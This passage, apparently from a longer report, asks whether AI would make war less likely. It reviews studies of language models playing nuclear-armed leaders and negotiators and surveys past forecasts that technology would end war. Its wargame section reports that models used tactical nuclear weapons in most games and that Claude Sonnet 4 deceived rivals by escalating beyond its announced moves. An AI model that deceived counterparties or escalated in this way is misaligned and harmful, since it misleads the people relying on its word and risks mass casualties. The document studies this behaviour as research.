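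In a war against a nuclear rival, soldiers' lives would be a small part of what a leader stood to lose. Suppose a country that goes to war loses 10 units in soldiers' lives and runs a 5 percent chance of a nuclear exchange, in which it would lose another 1,000. Its expected loss is 10 + 50 = 60 units. Replacing soldiers with machines could remove at most the 10, so a leader already deterred by the nuclear risk would probably stay deterred.

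However, machines might also change how risky the leader thinks the war is. If the leader believed that a battle between machines had only a 1 percent chance of becoming nuclear, the expected cost would fall from 60 to 10. This belief has some basis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the expected deaths were disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Two great powers might similarly lose machines over a disputed reef and stop there. They would be much less likely to stop in a fight over Taiwan, because the loser would have a strong reason to attack something more valuable than machines.

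The RAND dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* models two major powers that confront each other over a third country. It concludes that autonomous weapons could make war somewhat more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic costs or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain. The dissertation also found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention.

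The model suggests how cheap machines could lead to a war between great powers even if neither wanted to attack the other. One might send drones into a smaller country where it would not have risked troops. If the other had promised to protect that country, it would then have to choose between fighting and breaking its promise.

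## How AI systems bargain and behave in simulated crises

Several arguments that advanced AI would make war less likely assume that AI systems would advise governments in a crisis, or negotiate for them, better than people would. Nobody can test superhuman negotiators yet, but researchers have put current language models in charge of fictional nuclear powers and had them bargain with one another.

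### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers that loosely resemble the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice in advance. They could choose from 30 actions: eight concessions, a return to pre-crisis positions, 11 kinds of diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure, and ten nuclear steps, up to an attack on cities.

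At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, a model threatened a strategic attack, the kind that destroys cities. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but only one did so because a model, Gemini, deliberately chose it. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Only a quarter of the 268 nuclear moves led the other side to de-escalate.

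| Model | Games won against other models | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it made strategic threats | Actions that matched its announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 86% | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 64% | 36% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | 79% | 29% | 50% |

Claude's deception was the most effective. At low stakes it usually did what it had announced. Once it was making serious nuclear moves, it went further than announced 60 to 70 percent of the time, and its rivals failed to adjust. The models chose an announcement and an action separately, which invited deception, but nobody told them to lie. An AI negotiator that builds trust to exploit it would make it even harder for rivals to learn anything from each other's words.

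GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons more often, and won more often, when the game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it used them in only one of six games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in all eight games and won six. A government that had tested it only in open-ended crises would have underestimated how likely it was to use nuclear weapons under a deadline.

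### How much the rules decided

The 95 percent figure is a share of games, not of decisions. An average game had about 16 turns, and so about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 10 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 percent of games would include at least one strike. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or something more severe in at most 11 percent of its actions.

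The critique's main target is Payne's rule for accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. Accidents never made an action milder, and they caused two of the three all-out wars. This is a fair objection to the counts of nuclear use, but the rule does not explain why no model made a concession, since a concession could not trigger an accident.

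The game's scoring explains more of the escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore lost territory and gained nothing in return. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat against cities also counted no more than a lesser nuclear threat, so a player that wanted its gravest threats to count had a reason to use a nuclear weapon first. Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. The leaders read in one that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that they would lose their allies if they backed down.

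The game's most important omission, for the theory of war, is that it gave the players no way to agree on a division of the territory. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so there was no bargaining range for a skilled negotiator to find. However, the rules did not make nuclear war inevitable. In a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got quite different results from a looser game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they let AI players write their own moves and set their own aims in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, and did so again when the analysts gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used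 nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the free choice of moves or the absence of a set goal explains the difference from Payne's results. But in their game, the new goal was the only change before the nuclear strikes, so it is the more likely cause. That would be only limited reassurance, because a government would almost certainly give its AI adviser a goal.

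Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, most of which concerns threats and resolve. States also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, where they don't reach the training data. Some models may simply be repeating history. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

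If the goal causes the escalation, a government could fix it by rewriting its instructions to the model, but if the training text causes it, the developer would have to change the model itself.

### What models recommend when asked once

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, is the largest test of single decisions. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied which country had to decide, and repeated every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

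Even a small risk of nuclear use at each decision adds up, because a crisis involves many decisions. If the chance of a nuclear strike were 2 percent per decision, a game with 31 decisions would have a 47 percent chance of at least one strike.

The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who wanted support for a threat could keep asking until the model gave it. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this gap may reflect real differences in the two countries' situations and doctrines.

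The questions on arms control come closest to testing whether models favour agreements. When the only options were to cooperate or not, two of the models, GLM and Gemini, declined to cooperate about 70 percent of the time. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, the models picked it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. Most real agreements are conditional, so the original options left out the most useful answer.

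In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested which circumstances make a model favour military intervention. GPT-4o-mini read five invented crises, each with every combination of seven circumstances, and rated its willingness to invade from 0 to 100. The average rating across 64,000 answers was 35. The table shows how much each circumstance changed the rating.

| Circumstance | Change in score |
|---|---|
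| High public support at home | +25.6 |
| High chance of victory | +22.9 |
| A closing window of opportunity | +1.1 |
| Heavy civilian deaths in the invaded country | −5.7 |
| Severe economic damage | −6.5 |
| Heavy military deaths | −7.6 |
| Universal international condemnation | −8.9 |

The model's choices seem to depend much more on the chance of winning than on the losses expected from the war, which would weaken every argument that relies on expected losses to deter war. But the comparison depends on how far apart the alternatives were. A high chance of victory was at least 70 percent and a low one at most 30, whereas "high" civilian deaths meant at least 10,000 and "low" meant at most 5,000. A wider gap in deaths might have had a larger effect.

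Chupilkin also gave one of the crises to four other models, and the results varied more than Chupilkin's description of them as remarkably consistent suggests. GPT-4o's average score was 2, which left little room for circumstances to affect it, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 39 and became less willing to invade when victory was likely. Claude Sonnet 3.5's score also rose by 19 points when the window of opportunity was closing, a factor that had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini's score. A model that reacts so strongly to a closing window might advise a declining state to start a preventive war.

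### Earlier wargames

Concern about escalation goes back to tests of models that are now obsolete. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which five models each ran simulations with eight countries over 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models escalated, with no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation and that nuclear strikes were rare. It adds that a 2025 test of 12 newer models found similar dangers, and that better reasoning did not reduce them.

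Another early wargame compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. Such comparisons with people are rare. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues made one, so their results cannot show whether people would have done better in the same position.

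The newer models' behaviour is easier to interpret. Rivera's models escalated abruptly and for no clear reason, while Payne's models predicted their rivals' moves and managed their own reputations. These abilities made them better at a competitive game, but not more peaceful. The games differ too much, though, to measure a trend from one generation of models to the next.

### Whether talking helps

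A simpler game isolates the effect of communication. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had copies of the same model choose each round between attacking and doing nothing. The payoffs ranked as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma over arming, with attacking in place of arming. The first attack ended the game. Four models played 20 games each under every set of rules:

| Rules | Games that ended in war |
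|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, no messages | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds, no messages | 100% |

Messages reduced war by about a third even though they were not binding. In some games GPT-5 proposed a rule that each side should announce any attack one round ahead. A player who intended a surprise attack would have gained by breaking this rule, so the rule could help only players who already preferred peace.

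The result for games of known length is less favorable to the idea that better reasoning brings peace. In the tenth and final round, the players have no future cooperation to lose, so each does best to attack. Both can foresee this and neither can commit to peace, so neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth round, and the same logic extends back to the first. Several models wrote out this argument correctly, and three-quarters of these games ended in the first round.

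The choice of model mattered even more than the messages. Across all the rules, 96 percent of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 33 percent of those played by Anthropic's Sonnet. Sonnet never attacked in the two-player games of unknown length, with or without messages.

### Negotiation and mediation

Commercial negotiations have clearer outcomes than wargames, because researchers can count the deals and measure what each side gets from them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a contest in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another. The researchers scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warmth was an important factor in success. Dominance increased what a negotiator got from the agreements it reached, but had no significant effect on other outcomes.

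Mediation differs from bargaining because a mediator isn't trying to win a share for itself. The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. It reads each person's opinion on a political question, drafts a statement for the whole group, and revises the draft after people criticise it. In experiments with 5,734 participants in Britain, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

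Rival governments could use such a system to find wording that both could sign. But the participants had little to gain by misrepresenting their opinions, while a government has a motive to mislead a mediator about the least it would accept. The participants also didn't have to carry out what the group agreed, whereas governments would, and the mediator cannot make either side keep the deal.

### Winning more and agreeing more

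A good negotiator can get a government a larger share of each deal or reach deals that would otherwise have failed. Only reaching those additional deals prevents wars, but a larger share is usually worth more to the government paying for the negotiator.

Suppose A and B go through 100 disputes, each over a good worth 100. They settle 90 of them by an equal split and fight over the other 10. Each side has an even chance of winning a war and loses 10 by fighting, so a war is worth 40 to A on average, and A gets an average of 49 per dispute. A can now buy one of two AI negotiators. The first gets A 57 instead of 50 in each settlement but prevents no wars, which raises A's average to 55.3. The second prevents half the wars but leaves A's share of each settlement at 50, which raises the average only to 49.5.

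A will buy the first negotiator, and would do so even if its toughness caused four times as many wars, because 60 settlements worth 57 each and 40 wars worth 40 each still average 50.2. B has the same reason to buy one. If the two negotiators then cancel each other out, the settlement shares return to 50 and the only lasting effect is more wars.

The effect of dominance in the 2025 contest gives some reason to expect this. Payne also reports an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with nearly 32,000 decisions, in which Google's model exploited cooperative opponents and OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them. A government that chose a negotiator by its score in contests like these could end up with a model that exploits cooperative opponents.

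A negotiator's average profit can therefore rise while agreements become rarer, so researchers need to report them separately. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports both for nine language models that bargained as carriers and shippers in a simulated market. Each model negotiated for 40 days in each role. The paper also compares models of three sizes, which can help show whether stronger models reach more deals or only take more from each. Even the largest models, with up to 70 billion parameters, are far from the superhuman bargainers in the optimistic argument.

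### A better test

A better test would give AI systems something to agree on. Pairs of systems would face a series of crises over a good worth 100, with no announced final round, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 10. The systems would write their own offers, and the researchers would keep separate records of how often they fought and how they divided the good.

In half of the crises, only one side would know whether it was weak or strong. In the other half, both sides would know everything, but one side's power would be about to grow. Within each half, some pairs could choose to prove their strength, some could make binding promises, some could do both, and some could do neither. If the theory is right, the option to prove strength should reduce wars only where strength is hidden. Binding promises should reduce wars where one side's power is about to grow, though players who used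 such promises to make ultimatums could fight more often.

Researchers could test the effect of skill separately by comparing stronger and weaker models without disclosure or binding promises. If the stronger models still fought less, bargaining ability itself would be preventing wars. If a stronger model paired with a weaker one only got a larger share, its ability would be helping its owner. Researchers would also need to vary whether they gave the players a goal, as League and Dawson propose for wargames, because this may affect the results more than anything else in the design.

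Such a test needs many more games than Payne's 21. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the war rate from 40 to 30 percent, researchers would need about 350 independent crises under each set of rules, or about 2,800 for all eight. Running that many with language models costs little, but repeating games with one model cannot correct for a bias that all its copies share, so the test would have to include models from several developers.

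A model also loses nothing when its simulated country is destroyed. People could add real stakes by playing with their own money and deciding whether to accept the terms their AI negotiators reached, as a government would. Pairs of people playing without AI would provide the missing comparison. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether simulated wars become rarer as the negotiators improve.

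## What became of earlier forecasts that technology would end war

Since at least the 1840s, people have predicted that freer trade or a new technology would end war, and most of their reasons reappear in arguments about AI. The forecasters' record looks worse than it is because several of the best-known predictions are quoted without their conditions or context.

### Free trade and the Atlantic cable

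Richard Cobden, a manufacturer and member of Parliament, campaigned against the Corn Laws, Britain's taxes on imported grain. Cobden (1846), in *Free Trade, Speech 20*, told a Manchester audience that free trade would draw people together as gravity draws matter, "uniting us in the bonds of eternal peace". He thought nations that traded freely would stop wanting large empires and so would no longer need great armies and navies. But he was imagining the world a thousand years later, and he admitted he had "probably dreamt" it.

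Cobden's short-term forecast is easier to check. He expected every tariff in Europe to change within five years of Britain adopting free trade. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, but France did not sign a trade agreement with Britain until 1860. According to an introduction to Cobden's speech, he negotiated this agreement himself and had opposed Britain's war against Russia in the Crimea a few years earlier.

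In August 1858 the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic carried greetings between Queen Victoria and the American president, James Buchanan. According to the text of his message in The Spectator, Buchanan hoped the cable would be "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship between the kindred nations". The Bristol Mirror, quoted in The Orkney News' *Europe and America are united by Telegraph* (2026), expected the telegraph to create "bonds of peace between foreign nations" wherever it spread. Neither explained how the telegraph would bring peace. Buchanan also asked all Christian nations to treat the cable as neutral "even in the midst of hostilities", so he did not expect it to end war everywhere.

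The cable was slow and failed within weeks. According to Cookson's *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable*, the queen's 98-word message took sixteen and a half hours to send. A reliable connection came only in 1866. Britain and the United States have not fought each other since the cable was laid, but their peace dates from 1815.

Buchanan's hope for neutral cables failed. In the First World War the Royal Navy cut Germany's undersea cables, and British codebreakers read the messages that Germany sent by other routes. One was the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, in which Germany offered Mexico the return of its lost territories if it joined the war. The telegram's publication helped bring the United States into the war.

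### Whether the telegraph hastened war

The telegraph had already played a part in the outbreak of war in 1870. France objected when a Prussian prince became a candidate for the Spanish throne. The prince withdrew, but France demanded a promise that he would never try again, and the Prussian king refused. Bismarck, the king's chief minister, shortened the telegram reporting this refusal so that it read like an insult, and gave it to the press. France declared war within a week. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* suggests that earlier, slower diplomacy might have resolved the quarrel. That is possible, but Bismarck wanted the quarrel and could have edited and published a letter in the same way.

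The crisis of July 1914 is a better test, because several governments were trying to avoid a general war. On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept an ultimatum, and on 31 July Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising. Such deadlines would have made no sense if messages had still taken a week to arrive. Austria-Hungary also declared war by telegram, which the historian Luigi Albertini, quoted by Yellin, called a first in history.

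*Under the Wire* (Steury 2004), published in the CIA's history journal, reviews the historian David Nickles's book on how the telegraph affected diplomacy. The telegraph moved decisions from ambassadors to foreign ministries and let public opinion form during a crisis. Diplomats regretted losing the days or weeks between messages, when tempers could cool. Faster messages could also cause confusion. *The Thirteen Days*, a chronicle of the 1914 crisis, compares that crisis to a play in which all the actors speak at once, often making it impossible to match answers to questions.

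But Steury doubts that speed caused the war. Austria-Hungary took more than three weeks after the assassination of its archduke to send the ultimatum, which was ample time to reflect. Steury puts more weight on the hesitation of the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, which left Britain's position unclear. On 13 July an American consular official in Budapest, under orders to save money, even sent his warning of war by letter rather than by telegraph. It reached Washington on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war.

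The telegraph also delayed the war slightly. On 29 July the Tsar cancelled a general mobilisation after receiving a telegram from the Kaiser, but he ordered it again the next day. A letter would have arrived too late to cause this delay.

Whether faster messages help prevent war depends on how fast armies mobilise. Suppose a settlement takes five exchanges of messages. If each exchange takes four days by courier and armies need 40 days to mobilise, diplomats finish with 20 days to spare. If the telegraph shortens each exchange to a day, but railways and telegraphed orders shorten mobilisation to four days, the armies are ready a day before the diplomats finish. AI that helped diplomats simulate a crisis could also leave them too little time to settle it if it sped up military operations as well.

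The telegraph probably did some harm in the last week of July 1914, when generals thought each day mattered. It did not create the fears behind their urgency, and it could not make governments believe each other. Russia's warning about Serbia reached Berlin in plenty of time, but German leaders thought it was a bluff.

### Weapons too deadly to use

According to National Geographic (2017), Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, wrote to the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner that his factories might end war "sooner than your congresses". He wrote that this would happen on the day when two army corps could annihilate each other in a second. A catchier version, which compares dynamite with a thousand world conventions, usually circulates without a source and leaves out this condition. No weapon of 1914 came close to meeting the condition, so the First World War did not refute him.

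Hiram Maxim, who invented the first fully automatic machine gun, seems to have predicted less than people now claim. Many books claim he said the gun would make war impossible, but that remark is hard to trace. A New Zealand newspaper column of 1917, *Inviting a Review*, reported only that he had said it would "tend to shorten wars". By then machine guns had helped prolong the First World War for more than two years.

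The most detailed forecast came from Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who spent eight years studying modern warfare. In *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899), he called war between great powers impossible, in particular war between the alliance led by Germany and the alliance of France and Russia. His claim did not cover colonial campaigns or wars between small states.

Bloch started from the new rifles, which fired twelve times as fast as those of 1870, over a longer range and without smoke. He cited an estimate that 100 men in a trench could hit 336 of 400 attackers as they crossed 300 yards. Attackers would need to outnumber defenders by about eight to one, so "everybody will be entrenched in the next war". After terrible slaughter, generals would give up decisive attacks. The armies would then be stuck in a stalemate while trade stopped, food ran out and governments went bankrupt, until society broke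 down. By "impossible" he meant that a state could start such a war but could gain nothing from it.

Much of this came true between 1914 and 1918, including the trenches, the stalemate, the hunger and the collapse of the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian empires. But Bloch expected generals to stop attacking after one or two disasters, and they continued for four years. He also underestimated how long industrial societies could bear the strain.

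The claim that no such war would come belongs more to Bloch's English editor, W. T. Stead, than to Bloch. Stead chose the translation's title and wrote in the preface that "there is no war to come". Bloch called for arms control and an international court, according to Eurozine's *Overcoming war*. He would have had little reason to propose either if he had expected the prospect of ruin alone to keep the peace.

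Governments knew about the book. A council of Russian military experts examined it at the Tsar's request and wanted every staff officer to have a copy. Yet Europe's general staffs mostly responded to the danger of a long war by planning to win a short one. The same could happen if AI strengthens defences. A general who expects a long war to be ruinous may try to win before the enemy's defences are ready, and so may have more reason to strike first.

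### What Angell got right

Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest could not make the victor richer. Critics often remember him as declaring war impossible shortly before 1914, but the book's subtitle gives its subject as "the Relation of Military Power to National Advantage". He reasoned that modern wealth depended on credit and contracts that crossed borders, so if a German army looted the Bank of England, the resulting panic would ruin German businesses too. If Germany instead annexed a province and respected property there, the inhabitants would keep what they owned, and ordinary Germans would gain nothing.

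Angell was being misread even before the world war. When war broke out in the Balkans in 1912, Winston Churchill mocked people who had said that "the danger of war has become an illusion". *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (Angell, 1912) opens with this taunt and replies to it. Angell's view was that the profit people expected from war was an illusion, and he had told the Daily Mail in 1911 that he thought war not only possible but "extremely likely".

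The First World War mostly supports his claim that war is unprofitable. Britain and France won but ended the war deep in debt, and Germany paid only about a sixth of the reparations they demanded. But he underestimated how much a conqueror can take. He assumed that a conqueror would either respect private property or suffer for violating it, whereas Nazi Germany took more than a year's worth of French output in four years. Conquest proved unprofitable for Germany more because it then lost the war than because of any collapse of credit.

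Financial ties also restrained governments less than many of Angell's readers had hoped. Markets panicked in late July 1914, and the London Stock Exchange closed. Bankers had good reason to oppose the war but could not stop it. Governments responded to the panic by suspending debt payments, printing money and borrowing, and they paid for four years of fighting.

A deeper weakness is that Angell's argument deals with greed, while fear was much of the motive for war in 1914. German leaders worried about what Russia would do once it had grown stronger. If everyone had accepted Angell's view, they would have had less reason for that fear, because Russia would have seen nothing to gain by conquering Germany. But each government would also have had to be sure that its rivals accepted it. A German minister who agreed with Angell could still have prepared for war because he was unsure whether Russia's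 ministers agreed too.

### From wireless to supply chains

Guglielmo Marconi, a radio pioneer, told Technical World Magazine in 1912 that wireless would make war impossible "because it will make war ridiculous". In August 1914, intercepted radio orders that Russian armies had sent without a code helped German commanders win the Battle of Tannenberg.

Orville Wright gave a clearer reason for his hopes about aircraft. In a 1917 letter, he recalled that he and his brother Wilbur had thought their invention would make further wars "practically impossible", because aerial scouts would end surprise attacks. He wrote this in the middle of a war, and it is a recollection rather than a forecast recorded in 1903. He added that neither side could win because both had aircraft, so being able to see the enemy had produced a stalemate instead of peace. The idea was still reasonable, since Early and Gartzke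 later found that states with spy satellites were less likely to be attacked.

In the 1990s some people had similar hopes for the internet. Nicholas Negroponte, who directed the MIT Media Lab, predicted in 1997 that children of the future "are not going to know what nationalism is", because the internet would weaken borders. Nationalist movements and governments have since used it to recruit supporters and spread propaganda.

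The journalist Thomas Friedman made more testable claims. In the late 1990s he observed that no two countries with a McDonald's had fought each other since both had one. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 was an early exception, and Russia's invasions of Georgia and Ukraine were clearer ones. In *The World Is Flat* (2005) he replaced this with the "Dell theory", which holds that two countries in the same major supply chain, such as that of the computer maker Dell, will not fight each other while both remain in it. Friedman thought membership would make governments think harder before going to war, but he did not claim that it guaranteed peace.

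The Dell theory applies only while both countries remain in the same supply chain, which makes it hard to refute. If two rivals cut their supply chains and then went to war, the war would be consistent with the theory, even though their earlier trade had not prevented it. This condition matters more now than it seemed to in 2005, because the United States and China have been restricting each other's access to chips and rare earths.

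### The forecast about nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons came much closer to meeting Nobel's condition. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that armed forces had so far existed mainly to win wars and must now exist mainly to avert them. He argued that fear of retaliation would deter even a state that could destroy its enemy's cities. According to The Diplomat (2021), physicists and political scientists went further and expected nuclear weapons to make war obsolete or at least marginal.

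The stronger version failed because conventional wars continued. Brodie's narrower point has held up much better. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly in a major war, despite four decades of hostility. Some nuclear powers have fought each other, but within limits. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought around Kargil in 1999 and fought again in 2025.

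Horror alone does not explain the difference between nuclear weapons and earlier ones. Armies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, and The Diplomat notes that chemical weapons later acquired a stigma without making war unthinkable. Nuclear retaliation is quicker and more certain. A leader in 1914 could imagine winning before the losses mounted, while a leader facing hundreds of surviving warheads can expect to lose whole cities within hours. (Whether AI would preserve that retaliation is part of the argument about deterrence.)

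### Whether the peace since 1945 is more than luck

Whether the nuclear forecast succeeded depends partly on whether anything changed in 1945. In 1986, the historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period since then the "long peace". In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker placed it within a decline in violence over many centuries. *Resources*, a news summary from that time, reported that annual battle deaths had fallen by more than 90 percent since the late 1940s.

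Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested whether luck could explain the pattern. He first published the test in 2018 and describes it in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019). He took the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle, and counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625, as about a quarter of them did.

| Period | Large wars begun | Average interval |
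|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset then simulated many alternative histories. Each kept the years in which the 95 wars began but gave every war a size drawn at random from the real ones, so the chance that a given war would be large never changed. Sixty-two percent of these histories had a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003. About 11 percent had a stretch as violent as 1914–1939. A long quiet period is therefore common even if nothing has made war less likely.

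By Clauset's estimate, the peaceful pattern would have to last until about 2100 before it became statistically unusual. If the risk has not changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is about 43 percent in any century.

This does not prove that the risk is unchanged, because large wars are so rare that the test could easily miss a real improvement. Clauset concludes only that any change was not dramatic. He also says that peace among the European powers may have been real but hidden in the worldwide totals by more frequent wars elsewhere.

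A rough count of wars between great powers gives a more hopeful result. There were seven major ones between 1815 and 1945, or one every 18.6 years on average: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. Since 1945 there has been at most one, in Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought. If such wars still began at random at the old rate, the chance of one or none in 81 years would be about 7 percent. This suggests that they have become less frequent, but it is far from conclusive, because seven wars are a tiny sample and the powers had also avoided fighting each other from 1815 to 1853.

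Researchers also disagree about how to measure war. Pinker divides deaths by population. If the population quadruples and wars kill as many people as before, the death rate falls by three-quarters. Others divide the number of wars by the number of pairs of states that could fight. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs and 200 states form 19,900, so the same number of wars would look about sixteen times rarer. Clauset uses totals because he sees little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population or to the number of pairs. Totals measure how much war the world has, while a rate per person is closer to the danger each of us faces.

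In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller compared how often states used force with how many opportunities they had to use it. He found no decline in how readily states started conflicts until the Cold War ended, and no sign that wars had become less likely to grow very deadly. If he is right, the decline came more than forty years after nuclear weapons were introduced, too late to be a simple effect of them.

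Other methods do find earlier changes. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reviews studies that search the data for a date after which wars became smaller. Several identify about 1950, and one also identifies 1965, but the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 are candidates too. With so many possible dates, it is hard to attribute the change to any one cause.

*Forecasting* (2020) quotes the historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in the 1850s that wars had long been "becoming less frequent" and that Britain had just had nearly forty years of peace. Three wars between great powers followed within fifteen years.

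### The latest counts

The number of conflicts between states has recently risen sharply. *UCDP* (2026), the annual report of Uppsala University's conflict data programme, counted eight in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. There were two in 2023, and *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) counted four in 2024. Including civil wars, 65 conflicts involved at least one state in 2025, also a record. Thirteen of them each killed at least 1,000 people in battle that year, the most since 1992. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700, about 62 percent of the world's battle deaths.

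Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) contrasted these figures with Pinker's claim that wars were becoming rarer. The figures are strong evidence against the view that the decline was irreversible, but weaker evidence about great powers. The programme counts any conflict that kills at least 25 people in a year, so a border clash and the invasion of Ukraine each count as one. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) lists fighting between Thailand and Cambodia and between Afghanistan and Pakistan among the cases. Several of the others involved Israel and were part of one regional crisis. The world also has more than twice as many states as in 1946. None of the eight was a direct war between two great powers, though India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons.

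### What the earlier technologies could not do

Failed forecasts are easier to remember than successful ones. People quote Marconi because the First World War made him look foolish, while a forecast that came true seems obvious afterwards. Any war that trade or the telegraph prevented also left no record. So these failures cannot show that technology never makes war less likely, and the nuclear case suggests that it sometimes does.

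Supporters of the failed forecasts shared the mistake of treating heavier losses or faster messages as a cure for mistrust. Heavier losses make a deal easier to reach only if leaders expect them and fear them more than what a stronger rival might do later. Bloch's readers could believe that war would bring heavy losses and still hope to avoid them by winning quickly. Faster messages help leaders exchange promises but don't ensure that they keep them.

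Most of the optimistic arguments about AI resemble these forecasts. The argument from economic ties descends from Cobden's, and the hope that AI will let rivals see each other's strength resembles the Wrights' hope for aircraft. AI could still prevent war where weaker technologies failed to, as nuclear weapons may have done, but those who argue that it will have to show that the effect would be large enough.

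The claim that AI could enforce agreements differs from these earlier forecasts. Free trade, the telegraph, the machine gun and aircraft all left governments free to break agreements. An AI system that controlled the weapons could prevent that, and so deal with the commitment problem directly.

The closest precedents for this claim are institutions. Nobel eventually came to favor enforcement, writing to Suttner in January 1893 that wars would become impossible if all states agreed to turn against the first aggressor. The League of Nations tried something similar after 1920, but each member decided for itself whether to act. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the members imposed sanctions that left out oil, and Italy conquered the country. Members would have to consent to an AI enforcer beforehand, even though it would not depend on their courage during a crisis. The great powers refused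 to give that kind of consent in 1945, when they created a Security Council that could order action against an aggressor but each kept a veto over its decisions.
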